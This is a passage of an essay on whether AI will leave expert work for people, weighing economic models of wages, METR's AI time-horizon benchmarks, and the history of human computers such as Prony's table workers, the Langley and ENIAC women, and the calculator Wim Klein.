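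Pay and employment figures can't show whether jobs disappeared because few people qualified or because demand was saturated, since the best clerks might be the ones who stay in either case. It would help to know the amount of bookkeeping that companies bought. If that amount hardly grew while each clerk did far more, jobs would have disappeared even with plenty of qualified people. The difference matters for policy, because training more people would increase employment if few qualify, but would mostly push down pay if demand is saturated.

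The assumption that some easy work always remains is also less secure than it was. Autor and Thompson had in mind tasks like greeting customers and packing light boxes, which take little training but were still hard for machines in 2025. Amazon now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots over the coming decades. In a less technical essay, *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) expect this to make the remaining warehouse jobs more expert, after years in which software made them less so. That may well happen, but only if the warehouses still have technical work that robots can't do. The formal model assumes that machines never become able to do the most expert tasks, so nobody can use it to show that people will always have work.

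The tasks AI will take over are also harder to predict. Until recently, a computer could do a task only if programmers spelled out every step, which protected work that people do by feel and can't fully explain. As Autor and Thompson point out in the essay, AI can learn such work from examples, so the finding that computers mostly took over routine tasks may be a poor guide to the next few decades.

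The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), adds that employers can redesign jobs. Suppose AI takes over reading scans from a radiologist who also advises other doctors. The hospital could create a broader job that combines giving advice with checking the AI, or split these tasks between two specialists. A skill that hardly mattered in the old job could become the main requirement of a new one. Autor and Thompson allow tasks to enter and leave an occupation, but they don't model how employers group tasks into jobs.

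Gans also argues that people may do the remaining work better when they have more time for it. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can think harder about strategy, and if a case is only as strong as its weakest part, that extra care could be worth a lot. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in May 2026 that if AI did 90% of a job, everyone would do the other 10%. Each person would then produce ten times as much, so everyone could keep their job only if customers bought ten times as much or the remaining work expanded.

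Some economists doubt that automation has done much to shape American wages. In *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*, the Economic Policy Institute challenges broader accounts of inequality, including some of Autor's earlier work, by pointing out that demand shifted towards highly educated workers far more slowly in the 2000s than in earlier periods. Differences between two kinds of clerk could still depend on automation even if inequality across the whole economy has other causes. Expertise explains only a small share of the variation, which is consistent with both claims.

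### Applications to AI

In their 2026 essay, Autor and Thompson apply the model to medicine. Diagnosis is among a doctor's most expert tasks. If AI could do it reliably, nurse practitioners could take on work that only doctors do now. Nurse practitioners' pay might rise, doctors' pay might fall, and rural patients might get better care. Much would depend on the law, since doctors' associations would probably resist the change. Autor and Thompson also expect AI to affect senior and junior programmers differently, because writing basic code is a minor part of a senior programmer's work but a junior programmer's main skill.

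They also expect AI to create new kinds of expertise, as earlier technologies did. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940. But when value moves to new work, the people who gain are seldom the ones who lost from automation. Few factory workers became programmers when machines replaced them, and a radiologist whose skill loses its value will probably not become an AI researcher.

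Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, use the model to make a forecast. They had language models rate 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations for the expertise each requires now and the expertise it would require with a capable AI assistant. AI can open an occupation to more people by making a task easier, even if people still do the task. They weigh this against AI's effect on productivity, which tends to raise pay.

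Hosseini and Lichtinger found that AI would open fairly expert occupations to the most newcomers, but the most expert ones to relatively few. So few people are close to qualifying for the top occupations that even a large drop in the requirements lets in only a small number. Pay at the top therefore rises sharply in their simulation, and inequality between occupations increases overall. If this is right, the best experts could keep their scarcity value for longer than merely good ones. They warn that the ratings of what AI would change are hard to check.

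Another version of the model drops the assumption of a single ladder and uses a separate retraining time for each pair of occupations. A nurse can retrain as a doctor more easily than as a lawyer, even if medicine and law are equally demanding. Easier retraining on its own reduces inequality between occupations by about 9%, and about 80% of that effect arrives within nine years. The simulation treats AI as a single improvement, but over nine years AI might get good enough to take over the jobs people are retraining for.

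Some early evidence comes from the labour market study by Klein Teeselink and Carey, which found, as the first section mentioned, that pay rose where AI could take over the less skilled parts of a job. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports another result from the same study: job postings fell by an average of 6.1% after ChatGPT's release in occupations where AI could do many of the tasks.

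Accounts of the study differ on what happened to wages where AI could do the more specialised parts of a job. King's College London reports that they fell, whereas Hosseini and Lichtinger say only that this kind of automation did not raise advertised wages. Either result broadly fits the model's prediction about pay. The model also predicts that employment will grow in jobs that AI makes easier to enter, at least relative to other jobs, and an average fall in postings doesn't show whether that has happened. Employers may also have stopped hiring because they were unsure what AI would soon be able to do. The fall in postings was larger in countries where dismissing workers is difficult.

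Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's. They are less certain about 2040 and 2050, and they take seriously the possibility that machines will eventually do everything better and more cheaply than people. In that case, knowing which tasks required expertise would no longer help a forecaster predict wages.

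## The view that general AI will take the remaining work too

Autor and Thompson's accounting clerks earned more because people still had to trace errors. On the third view, this work stayed with the clerks because accounting software could record payments but could not learn to trace errors, so automating that task required somebody to build something new. A general AI that records payments could learn to trace errors next, and then learn whatever new work grew up around that, so there would be no stable set of remaining tasks in which people's skills became more valuable.

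Dario Amodei argued along these lines in February 2026, using chess as his example. He said that for 15 to 20 years, people who checked a chess engine's moves improved its play, until they no longer added anything. He thought the period when people can still improve an AI's work might be brief in software. Amodei's company sells AI that writes software, so he knows the subject well but also has a financial interest in it.

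Chess supports the idea that working alongside a machine can be temporary, but one game can't show that this period gets shorter. The reason to expect a shorter period in software is that a better chess engine was only better at chess, whereas a better general model improves at writing code, testing it and deciding what to build at the same time. The person checking the code therefore can't count on any of those jobs staying the same.

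### Horses

In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief expected people's role in production to shrink, just as the role of horses had shrunk when farmers bought tractors.

Railways were at first a complement to horses. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, about six times as many as in 1840, even though railways had spread across the country in between. Trains took over long-distance haulage, but there were far more goods, and horses still had to move them to and from the station. A forecaster in 1900 could have concluded that machines increased the demand for horses. Then the internal combustion engine took over the short trips and the ploughing as well, and by 1960 about 3 million horses and mules were left.

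Horses supplied muscle power and could not learn other jobs, whereas people have moved into new kinds of work many times. That ability protects people only while they learn the new work sooner than machines do. People also own property and vote, so even if their skills became worthless, they could live on income from machines or protect their own incomes by restricting what machines are allowed to do.

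### A model in which wages rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) turn the argument into an economic model. They break work into elementary tasks much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' faces. They rank these tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do everything below a threshold that rises over time.

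Korinek and Suh answer the argument that technology always creates new work by saying that new jobs only recombine old elementary tasks. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what output is wanted, writes an instruction, reads the result and judges whether to try again. People did all of these things before generative AI existed. A machine that could do each of them could probably do the new job as soon as the job was created.

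To see how wages behave in the model, suppose an economy has one unit of labour and nine units of machinery, and a unit of either is equally productive at any task machines can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, so doing more of one task is a poor replacement for doing less of another. If machines can do a share s of the tasks, output is Y = 1 ÷ (s²/9 + (1 − s)²) and the wage is Y²(1 − s)² for s up to 0.9. Above s = 0.9, both stay constant.

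| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 2 | 1.96 |
| 60% | 5 | 4 |
| 75% | 8 | 4 |
| 80% | 9 | 3.24 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 100% | 10 | 1 |

At first, automation makes people better off. Machines produce plenty of whatever they can make, so the tasks that still need people limit total output and pay well. The wage peaks when machines can do about 68% of the tasks. After that, people crowd into fewer tasks. At 90%, a tenth of the tasks still need people and people make up a tenth of the economy's total capacity, so they are no longer scarce and earn what a unit of machinery earns.

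This is a problem for the second view, because a forecaster could correctly identify the work that only people can do and still wrongly expect it to pay well.

More machinery would delay the fall in wages. With 99 units instead of nine, the wage at 90% automation would be about 30 instead of 1. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation, which frees people to compete for the remaining tasks, and investment, which makes people scarce relative to machines. But once machines can do every task, the wage in this example is 1 no matter how much machinery there is.

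Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. If machines take over a constant fraction of tasks each period and harder ones always remain, wages rise forever. If machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five, the economy grows about ten times faster than in the first case, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. (The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave a range of five to 20 years in 2023.) In the fourth future, AI quickly automates a large block of work and then reaches a long series of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then recover once investment catches up. Korinek's later overview, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), also warns that wages may fall if automation is too fast, even if never complete.

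Much therefore depends on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. They probably do, since a brain with finite computing capacity performs all of them. But Korinek and Suh point out that society may also choose to keep machines out of some tasks, which would leave people with work that machines could do.

The model can't show how quickly machines are approaching the limit, because Korinek and Suh assume a rate. They also assume that AI doesn't affect this rate, which looks doubtful now that AI does some of the research that improves AI.

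### METR's time horizons

The best-known evidence on the rate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people needed. A model's *time horizon* is the human task time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

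In March 2025 the leading models had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, about tenfold a year, a 27-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in a little under two years.

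METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon describes how difficult the work is for people, not how long an AI can run unattended. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a model doesn't succeed half the time on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

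The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If that also applies to the newest tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

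Equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress less impressive. It affects the growth since March 2025 less, because the leading models were already past the easier range by then.

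### From test tasks to whole jobs

A longer horizon supports the third view only if AI can also do the rest of the job. METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. First, the people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knows the project would often be much faster. Second, the tasks come mainly from three technical fields. Third, the tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. They come with full instructions and a result that a computer can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and looser standards of success.

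Kinniment and colleagues therefore added work that calls for more judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the tests and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

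Tests in real workplaces give similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its index of AI capabilities.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. He estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the same models, his estimate from benchmarks is 33 times longer than the one from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than the one from Google's. Part of the gap may come from converting scores from a different index into METR's units. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible for anyone.

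A supporter of the third view can accept all this and still argue that real work is only a few years behind. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, though from different starting points, and Kinniment and colleagues see improvement on tasks that are hard to score. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than one would expect from the benchmarks. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and 18 months will be far too short, though four months of data from one company are not enough to settle the question.

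Judgement might also take longer to automate. Developers have made AI better at programming and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which works well when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Barak and Edelman expected AI's advantage to shrink in much the same kind of work. So the work most likely to remain with people is work that nobody can quickly check, though people also find it hard to learn from feedback that arrives years late.

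### Comparative advantage

Economists often reply that people could keep working even if machines were better at everything. Suppose a machine can write ten reports or check twenty invoices in an hour, and a person can write one report or check ten invoices. If the number of machines is limited, using one to check invoices leaves less machine time for reports. A person who checks ten invoices frees half an hour of machine time, enough for five reports. An employer should be willing to pay that person up to the value of five reports, although the person could have written only one in the same time.

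The principle is sound, but it guarantees only that people are worth hiring at some wage. Suppose a person needs $4 an hour to live on. If machine time costs $30 an hour because computing power is scarce, the half hour a machine would need for the invoices is worth $15, and the person can live well. If machine time costs $1 an hour, nobody will pay more than 50 cents for the same invoices, which is too little to live on even though comparative advantage still holds.

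This happened to horses. In 1950, a tractor's advantage over a horse was surely smaller for some jobs than for others, but few farmers would feed a horse all year to do those jobs.

The reply therefore depends on the forecast that machine labour will remain expensive. The economist Noah Smith defended it in 2024, arguing that computing power will always be limited and will have more valuable uses than the work people can do. He may be right for a long time, since chips, power stations and data centres take years to build. But a high price for machine time is also a reason to build more of them. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns at first, then to become ordinary capital once enough of it exists. They also show that fixed resources, such as minerals, could hurt workers by holding back growth.

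### Work that people want a person to do

Some customers care who does the work. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society keeps for people even though machines could do them, such as priest and judge. In their model, enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible.

Unlike comparative advantage, this reply could hold even if machine labour cost almost nothing, because people who want a human priest would not accept a free robot instead. The number of such jobs is uncertain. If most other wages had collapsed, much of the demand would have to come from people who own machines or receive public payments. The preference may also fade. Many people would probably choose a human doctor over an equally good machine, but fewer would if the machine made half as many mistakes.

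The reply is also much weaker for strategy than for livelihoods. A country can keep human judges for as long as it likes, but keeping human military planners would be much riskier if a rival's machines planned better.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI will change the economy over decades. Inventing a method, turning it into products and getting organisations to use them are separate steps, and the last depends on how quickly people, firms and laws can change. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and working practices around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to be specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

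Cheap machine labour does not remove these obstacles. A hospital that can't legally let an AI prescribe drugs gains nothing from a lower price. But a very low price gives firms a strong reason to lobby for new laws, and founders a reason to start companies with hardly any employees and no old practices to change. Supervision is also a task that a general AI might learn. Amodei's remark about chess directly challenges this part of their argument, since checking the machine's moves was the job that disappeared.

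Slowing automation may do more for workers than postpone the same outcome. In Korinek and Suh's model, it gives investment time to catch up, so labor stays scarce for longer. They find that deliberately slowing automation could bring workers large gains, but society would give up a growing share of output. But wages still collapse if machines eventually do every task.

### The problem of selected cases

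A different objection applies to all three views. Writers on AI keep returning to calculators and chess, which are famous because the machine won. Radiology could have become another such example. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better, but hospitals still train and employ them. We can't tell from successes alone how often machines take over an expert skill, or how long they need.

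Looking only at cases where machines surpassed people is more defensible for studying what happens to the experts afterward, since other cases can't show that. But these cases are still biased toward skills where performance is easy to judge. Arithmetic has right answers and chess has winners, so everyone could see when people had fallen behind. In teaching or management, people might not notice the same change for years, and the experts might keep their pay in the meantime.

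Studies of whole labour markets largely avoid the problem because they start with a list of occupations, not a list of skills that computers took over. Bessen's census count and Autor and Thompson's study of 303 occupations are therefore stronger evidence than any list of famous cases for the claim that automation has usually been partial, helping some experts and hurting others. However, Autor and Thompson got their employment result only by leaving out four occupations that had nearly vanished.

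The historical studies can't rule out the third view, because none of the machines they cover could learn whatever work came next. A complete survey of the work horses did between 1840 and 1900 would have shown demand for horses rising as machines spread, even though engines later replaced most of them.

Researchers could learn more by tracking how long people keep their new work after AI takes over part of their old work. When programmers stop writing code and start reviewing it, for example, researchers could record how long it is before AI reviews code as well as they do, and then how long their next job lasts. If these intervals stay at a decade or more, people have time to retrain and the second view remains a good guide. If each interval is shorter than the one before, as Amodei expects of software compared with chess, people will eventually lose the new work before they finish learning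 it.

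## Did human computers and mental calculators keep their value?

People who calculated for a living had a long time to find other work. Insurance firms began buying reliable calculating machines in the 1870s, and laboratories still employed human computers almost a century later. If experts can generally move to the work around the machines that replace them, these people should have been able to. Some did become programmers, and a book and a film have made a few of them famous, but it is much harder to find out what happened to the others. Mental calculators, who did long sums in their heads, had a far rarer ability, but by the end of the nineteenth century they were mostly entertainers.

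### Prony's logarithm factory

In the 1790s France's revolutionary government introduced the metric system, which divided the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90, so new trigonometric tables were needed. Gaspard de Prony, the engineer in charge of the national land survey, agreed to produce them, along with the logarithms of every whole number up to 200,000. Astronomers, navigators and engineers relied on logarithm tables because they turn multiplication into addition.

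Prony doubted that he would live long enough to finish the tables by the usual methods. Then he came across Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, in which each worker does one small step, and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. He described his workforce in an 1824 talk, *On the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometric Tables*. Four or five distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight "algebraicists", who knew advanced mathematics and had experience of turning formulas into numbers, prepared the starting figures. Seventy or eighty workers did the rest. They only had to be able to add, subtract and write clearly, and each did 900 to 1,000 sums a day. They produced about 99% of the 2.3 million numbers in the tables.

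The workers needed so little mathematics because of the *method of differences*, which extends a table by addition alone. Squares are the easiest example.

| Number | Square | Step up to the next square | Change in the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | |
| 4 | 16 | | |

The steps between the squares 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and each step is 2 more than the one before. To find the next square, a worker adds 2 to 7 to get 9, then adds 9 to 16 to get 25. Two more additions give 36. The worker never multiplies and doesn't need to know that the numbers are squares.

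Logarithms are harder because no column of their differences is exactly constant, but over a short stretch of the table the later columns change so little that workers can treat the last one as constant. The small error this causes grows quickly. If the starting second difference is slightly wrong, the error in the table after n steps is n(n − 1)/2 times as large, or 4,851 times after 99. Somebody therefore has to work out how many columns to use, how many spare digits to carry and how soon to start again from a fresh value. In Prony's workshop, the algebraicists filled in the top line of each 100-line sheet, and a worker filled in the other 99.

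Prony probably exaggerated the size of his workforce. Peaucelle (2012), in *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française*, used the survey office's records and counted eight mathematicians and 15 calculators. According to Peaucelle, the main calculations lasted from August 1794 to March 1795, and a second round to catch errors came later. Prony's own figures fit the smaller team better. At 1,000 sums a day per person, 2.3 million numbers would take 75 people about 31 working days and 15 people about 153. Peaucelle considers the project a failure that Prony skilfully concealed, since the great tables were never published in full. The project is therefore better evidence of how to organise calculation than of what the results were worth.

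### Calculation lost its standing first

Prony's workers used nothing more complicated than quill pens, but he called their work "purely mechanical" and remarked that the least intelligent of them tended to make the fewest mistakes. The English mathematician Charles Babbage concluded that a machine could do their job. By the early 1820s he had built a small engine that used two columns of differences, as in the table of squares. In a letter reprinted in *Babbage's Calculating Engines* (2010), he wrote that the engine produced such tables almost as fast as an assistant could write them down.

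The historian Lorraine Daston (2017) argues in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* that people began to see calculation as mindless well before machines did much of it. Calling it "mechanical" was already an insult. Daston told Gross (2020), in *Historicizing the Self-Evident*, that medieval universities had ranked the liberal arts above "mechanical" ones such as farming and cooking. Employers also hired people of low status to calculate, which probably lowered the work's standing further. The Royal Observatory at Greenwich used schoolboys, and later in the nineteenth century astronomers recruited women with degrees at half the wages of men.

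Calculation lost its prestige slowly and unevenly. Edwin Dunkin started as a computer at Greenwich in 1838, aged 17, and eventually became president of the Royal Astronomical Society. In his day the job could still lead to a scientific career, at least for a boy. The division of labour had already lowered the prestige of calculation, and machines probably removed most of what was left, since that loss came in the late nineteenth century, when machines were spreading through insurance offices.

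The division of calculation into simple steps was a good sign that machines would take it over, but a very poor guide to when. A forecaster might reason that if instructions are so exact that a schoolboy can follow them, a machine may be able to follow them too. Babbage reasoned this way and was right in the end. But Britain's *Nautical Almanac*, which published astronomical tables for sailors, began using calculating machines only around 1930, more than 130 years after Prony divided up the work of calculating his logarithms.

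### The first machines needed more people

Daston also found that calculating machines may at first have increased the number of people employed. In 1928 Leslie Comrie of the *Nautical Almanac* wanted to rent a punched-card machine to calculate the position of the Moon. This would cost £607, whereas the old method cost £500 a year. The £607 included £264 for rent, £100 for cards, £234 for young women to punch in the numbers and run the machine, and £9 for extra electricity.

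Before it used machines, Comrie's office gave a set of tables about the Moon to one experienced man, who returned them ready for the printer four or five months later. With machines, six or seven people shared the job, and the office had to give them 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Preparing the work took 20 to 30% of the total effort. The new methods were still at least 20% cheaper overall, partly because the women doing the work earned so little.

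Daston's evidence doesn't establish whether machines raised the total number of human computers, because it comes from particular offices and demand for calculation was also growing rapidly for other reasons. But it does show who lost work at the *Almanac*, which had relied on retired staff, clergymen and teachers who worked at home. Comrie described them as highly paid people "who knew nothing but logarithms", and he gave their work to junior staff with machines. Two brothers named Daniels stayed on because nobody else could be trusted to proofread the tables, but their superintendent thought them too set in their habits to use the machines. The machines did not reduce employment in calculation at this office, but much of the work passed from the old experts to other people.

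### Why the algebraicists' skill became valuable

In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*, Babbage pointed out that dividing up a job lets an employer buy exactly the amount of skill each step needs, so no one has to pay a mathematician to add. But somebody has to divide up the job, and in Prony's workshop the algebraicists did most of this. Daston calls their skill "analytical intelligence" and argues that it came to dominate large-scale calculation from the mid-nineteenth century.

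Clerks and machines both complemented this skill, because neither could do anything useful without instructions. Each new machine also needed new instructions, because the best method for a person with a pencil was seldom the best for a machine, and different machines multiplied in different ways. Georges Bolle, whose motto was "First organize, then mechanize," introduced punched cards at a French railway in the 1920s and found that every detail needed planning, down to how to number the types of freight.

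Gertrude Blanch had the same kind of skill. In 1938 the US government set up a project in New York that hired unemployed people to calculate mathematical tables. Blanch, who had a doctorate in algebraic geometry and 20 years' experience in business, broke the calculations into steps, much as a programmer does for an electronic computer, so that people with only basic skills could do them at the same time. Her team produced 28 volumes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026).

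This did little to help people who could only add and subtract. Prony's algebraicists already knew the mathematics when he hired them, and he mentions no worker who rose to join them. Prejudice also held women back. In 1931 the head of the *Nautical Almanac* saw no reason why women couldn't become assistants, but recommended keeping the top two posts for men.

### The computers at Langley

Human computers at Langley, an aeronautical laboratory in Virginia, had a better chance of advancing. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) traces the group's growth from five women in 1935 to 75 in 1942. By 1946 Langley had trained about 400.

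The computers took over calculations that engineers used to do. According to a 1942 report, they did more in a morning than an engineer could do alone in a day. They read pressures from photographs taken during wind-tunnel tests, calculated results with slide rules and desk calculators, and plotted them on graphs. They also had to smooth the data and know how to organise a long calculation, as Smithsonian magazine's *“Hidden Figures” and Human Computers* explains. Most of them had degrees. Their work was therefore closer to the algebraicists' than to that of Prony's adders, but their employer did not pay them accordingly. A junior computer earned $1,440 a year, while men with similar qualifications often started as junior engineers on $2,600. It was still a good job for a woman at the time. Rowena Becker, one of the computers, had earned $550 a year as a teacher.

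Langley's parent agency acquired an electronic computer in 1947, and a group led by Sara Bullock, one of the human computers, programmed it. The job of human computer lasted at least another 20 years, as Langley hired Christine Darden for it in 1967. Darden had studied programming at college. After five years without a promotion, she moved to sonic boom research, and she later earned a doctorate and became an engineer.

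Dorothy Vaughan is the best-known example of a human computer who successfully moved into programming. She joined Langley in 1943 and from 1949 led its segregated group of black women computers, which made her the agency's first black supervisor. In 1958 the agency became NASA and abolished the segregated units. Demand for human computers was also falling, and the Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer* notes that Vaughan and her colleagues could have lost their jobs. She became an expert in FORTRAN, a programming language that resembles ordinary mathematical notation. According to NASA's *Dorothy J. Vaughan*, she contributed to the Scout rocket programme before retiring in 1971.

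Vaughan kept her livelihood but was no longer a manager after 1958. NASA merged her unit into an integrated division just as electronic computers were taking over, so it's hard to say how much the machines contributed to her loss of rank. She also helped other women learn to program, which suggests that she was not the only one to succeed.

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California also employed women as computers. Around 1970 it replaced the job title "computer" with "engineer" and began requiring new recruits to have an engineering degree, which few women had. Helen Ling, who led the computing group, got around the requirement by hiring women as programmers and encouraging them to study for engineering degrees while they worked. Women already in the group could keep the better job, but women with the same background who applied a few years later would have needed help like Ling's to get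 in.

### The ENIAC programmers

During the Second World War, the US Army employed women to calculate firing tables, which gunners used to aim. Calculating one trajectory by hand took 30 to 40 hours, so the Army paid engineers at the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to do the same calculations.

*When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999) describes how six women who worked as human computers became programmers of the ENIAC. Herman Goldstine, the officer in charge of their training, chose "six of the best computers" in 1945. They had no manual. Kathleen McNulty, one of the six, remembered that someone gave them the wiring diagrams and told them to work out how the machine operated and then how to program it. They learned it well enough to trace a fault almost to a single vacuum tube.

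The women who set up problems on ENIAC found their knowledge of hand calculation useful, because they had to break each problem into steps and already knew what the steps should be. In February 1946 the *New York Times* reported that ENIAC had solved in 15 seconds a problem that would take a trained man several weeks. Light points out that the 15 seconds didn't include the time the women had spent setting up the problem. The machine had made their remaining work far more productive.

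The six programmers gained less from programming than one might expect. It brought slightly higher pay and status than other clerical jobs, but project leaders still regarded it as clerical, and the Army's press releases did not mention the women. They also had few other potential employers, since governments owned nearly all the early computers. As programming later became prestigious, men increasingly took it up. Women's share of American programming jobs fell from about 35% in 1990 to 26% in 2013, according to another Smithsonian magazine article. A forecaster in 1945 could have correctly predicted that programming would be the next valuable skill but been wrong about who would benefit from it.

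### What happened to everyone else

None of these histories includes a count of how many human computers moved up, stayed where they were or left when machines took over. Some of Langley's black computers became engineers, programmers and managers, as in the usual account, given in Scientific American's *The Story of NASA's Real "Hidden Figures"*. The available numbers are too incomplete to show whether this was typical.

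| Group | Size | What is known about later careers |
|---|---|---|
| Prony's adders | 70 to 80 by his account; 15 according to Peaucelle | Nothing about promotions |
| Women who worked on Harvard's photographs of stars | 216 identified | A few became distinguished astronomers; most stayed computers |
| The Army's wartime computers | Nearly 200 | Six chosen to program ENIAC |
| Langley's computers | About 400 trained by 1946 | McLennan and Gainer name fewer than a dozen who stayed for decades or moved to other work |

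The Army picked about 3% of its computers to program ENIAC. The figure is about 7.5% if we count only the 80 women who, according to the Dudley Observatory's *What Happened to the Women Computers?*, worked at the university. Neither figure is a success rate, because some of the others may have become programmers elsewhere, and many may not have wanted to. We can't make a rough estimate for Langley, because many personnel records no longer exist or are not online. Historians name the women who left papers, gave interviews or became well known, and these could be nearly all of those who moved up or a small fraction.

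High turnover makes displacement even harder to see. Employers expected women to leave when they married, and Comrie wrote in 1944 that they were useful in the years before they became "experts with the housekeeping accounts". If a quarter of a laboratory's computers left every year for reasons unrelated to machines, a laboratory that stopped hiring would lose more than two-thirds of them in four years without dismissing anyone. The young women it would otherwise have hired would lose out, but no history of the laboratory would include them. Much the same could happen today if companies use AI instead of hiring beginners.

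Automation may also have contributed less to the famous successes than it seems. Sallie Pero Mead joined the telephone company AT&T as a computer in 1915, became an engineer there in 1919 and later applied for six patents, all long before electronic computers. Talented human computers could sometimes get better jobs without any automation. Others, like Darden, did not get promotions even when they had the new skill. Women who asked for promotion were often refused, especially for posts supervising men. So a woman who never became a programmer may still have been able to do the work.

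### Mental calculators

In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, people thought that a child who could do huge sums in his head might become a great mathematician, as Carl Friedrich Gauss and Leonhard Euler had. Some adults with the gift also found serious work. Zacharias Dase, a German who gave public performances, calculated pi to 200 decimal places in 1844. On Gauss's advice, he later began factoring all the numbers in a range above six million, with funding from Hamburg. He died in 1861 before he had finished, and no machine had replaced him by then.

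By the 1890s scholars were more interested in prodigies as curiosities. The French psychologist Alfred Binet tested two of them, Jacques Inaudi and Pericles Diamandi, in his laboratory. He had one compete against four cashiers from the Bon Marché, a Paris department store, who were used to adding up prices in their heads. The prodigy beat all four on problems with many digits, but lost to the best cashier at multiplying small numbers. Binet decided that prodigies' really exceptional abilities were their memory for numbers and their power of attention.

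This result helps explain why a gift for mental calculation was worth so little in business. Shops needed small sums done, and ordinary staff with practice did those just as well. Prodigies were unbeatable only at problems that few employers needed solved mentally. Daston doesn't report what Inaudi or Diamandi earned, but she describes the calculating prodigies of their time as vaudeville acts. Human computers had paper, printed tables and, increasingly, machines, so scientists had little reason to hire someone who could calculate without them.

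The most interesting exception is Wim Klein, a Dutch mental calculator who had performed in circuses. CERN, a leading European physics laboratory near Geneva, hired him in 1958, when electronic computers were already in use. In CERN's *Remembering Wim Klein*, Frans Cerulus, then a junior physicist, recalls having to test him. He asked Klein to work out one line of a table that two expert human computers had prepared with desk calculators. Klein took about a minute and got a different answer. Cerulus spent ten minutes checking on his own calculator and found that Klein was right.

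Klein could do some things that a desk calculator could not. Cerulus needed some quantities as exact fractions, but the published tables gave only decimals such as 0.92308. Klein could see that this was 12/13. (Cerulus's account has 11/13, which must be a slip.) He knew the multiplication table up to 100 times 100 and the logarithms of the numbers from 2 to 100, and could remember a row of 50 digits an hour after hearing it.

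Klein's advantage did not last long. CERN installed its first electronic computer in October 1958, the year he arrived. By June 1964 it had one that could do about 100,000 multiplications a second. That month, Beck wrote in *Computers at CERN* (1964) that computers had taken "some time" to catch up with Klein. Klein was still useful to people who wanted a quick check, and he had learned to program. Cerulus remembers him as "rather unhappy" in those later years, because the calculations had become too complicated for him to do in his head. He was happiest when he could entertain people again.

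Even so, Klein stayed at CERN for 18 years, according to Symmetry's *‘Human calculator’ Wim Klein advanced physics, inspired others*. Judged by employment alone, his skill kept its value until 1976, but it had already lost most of its practical value to the laboratory by the early 1960s.

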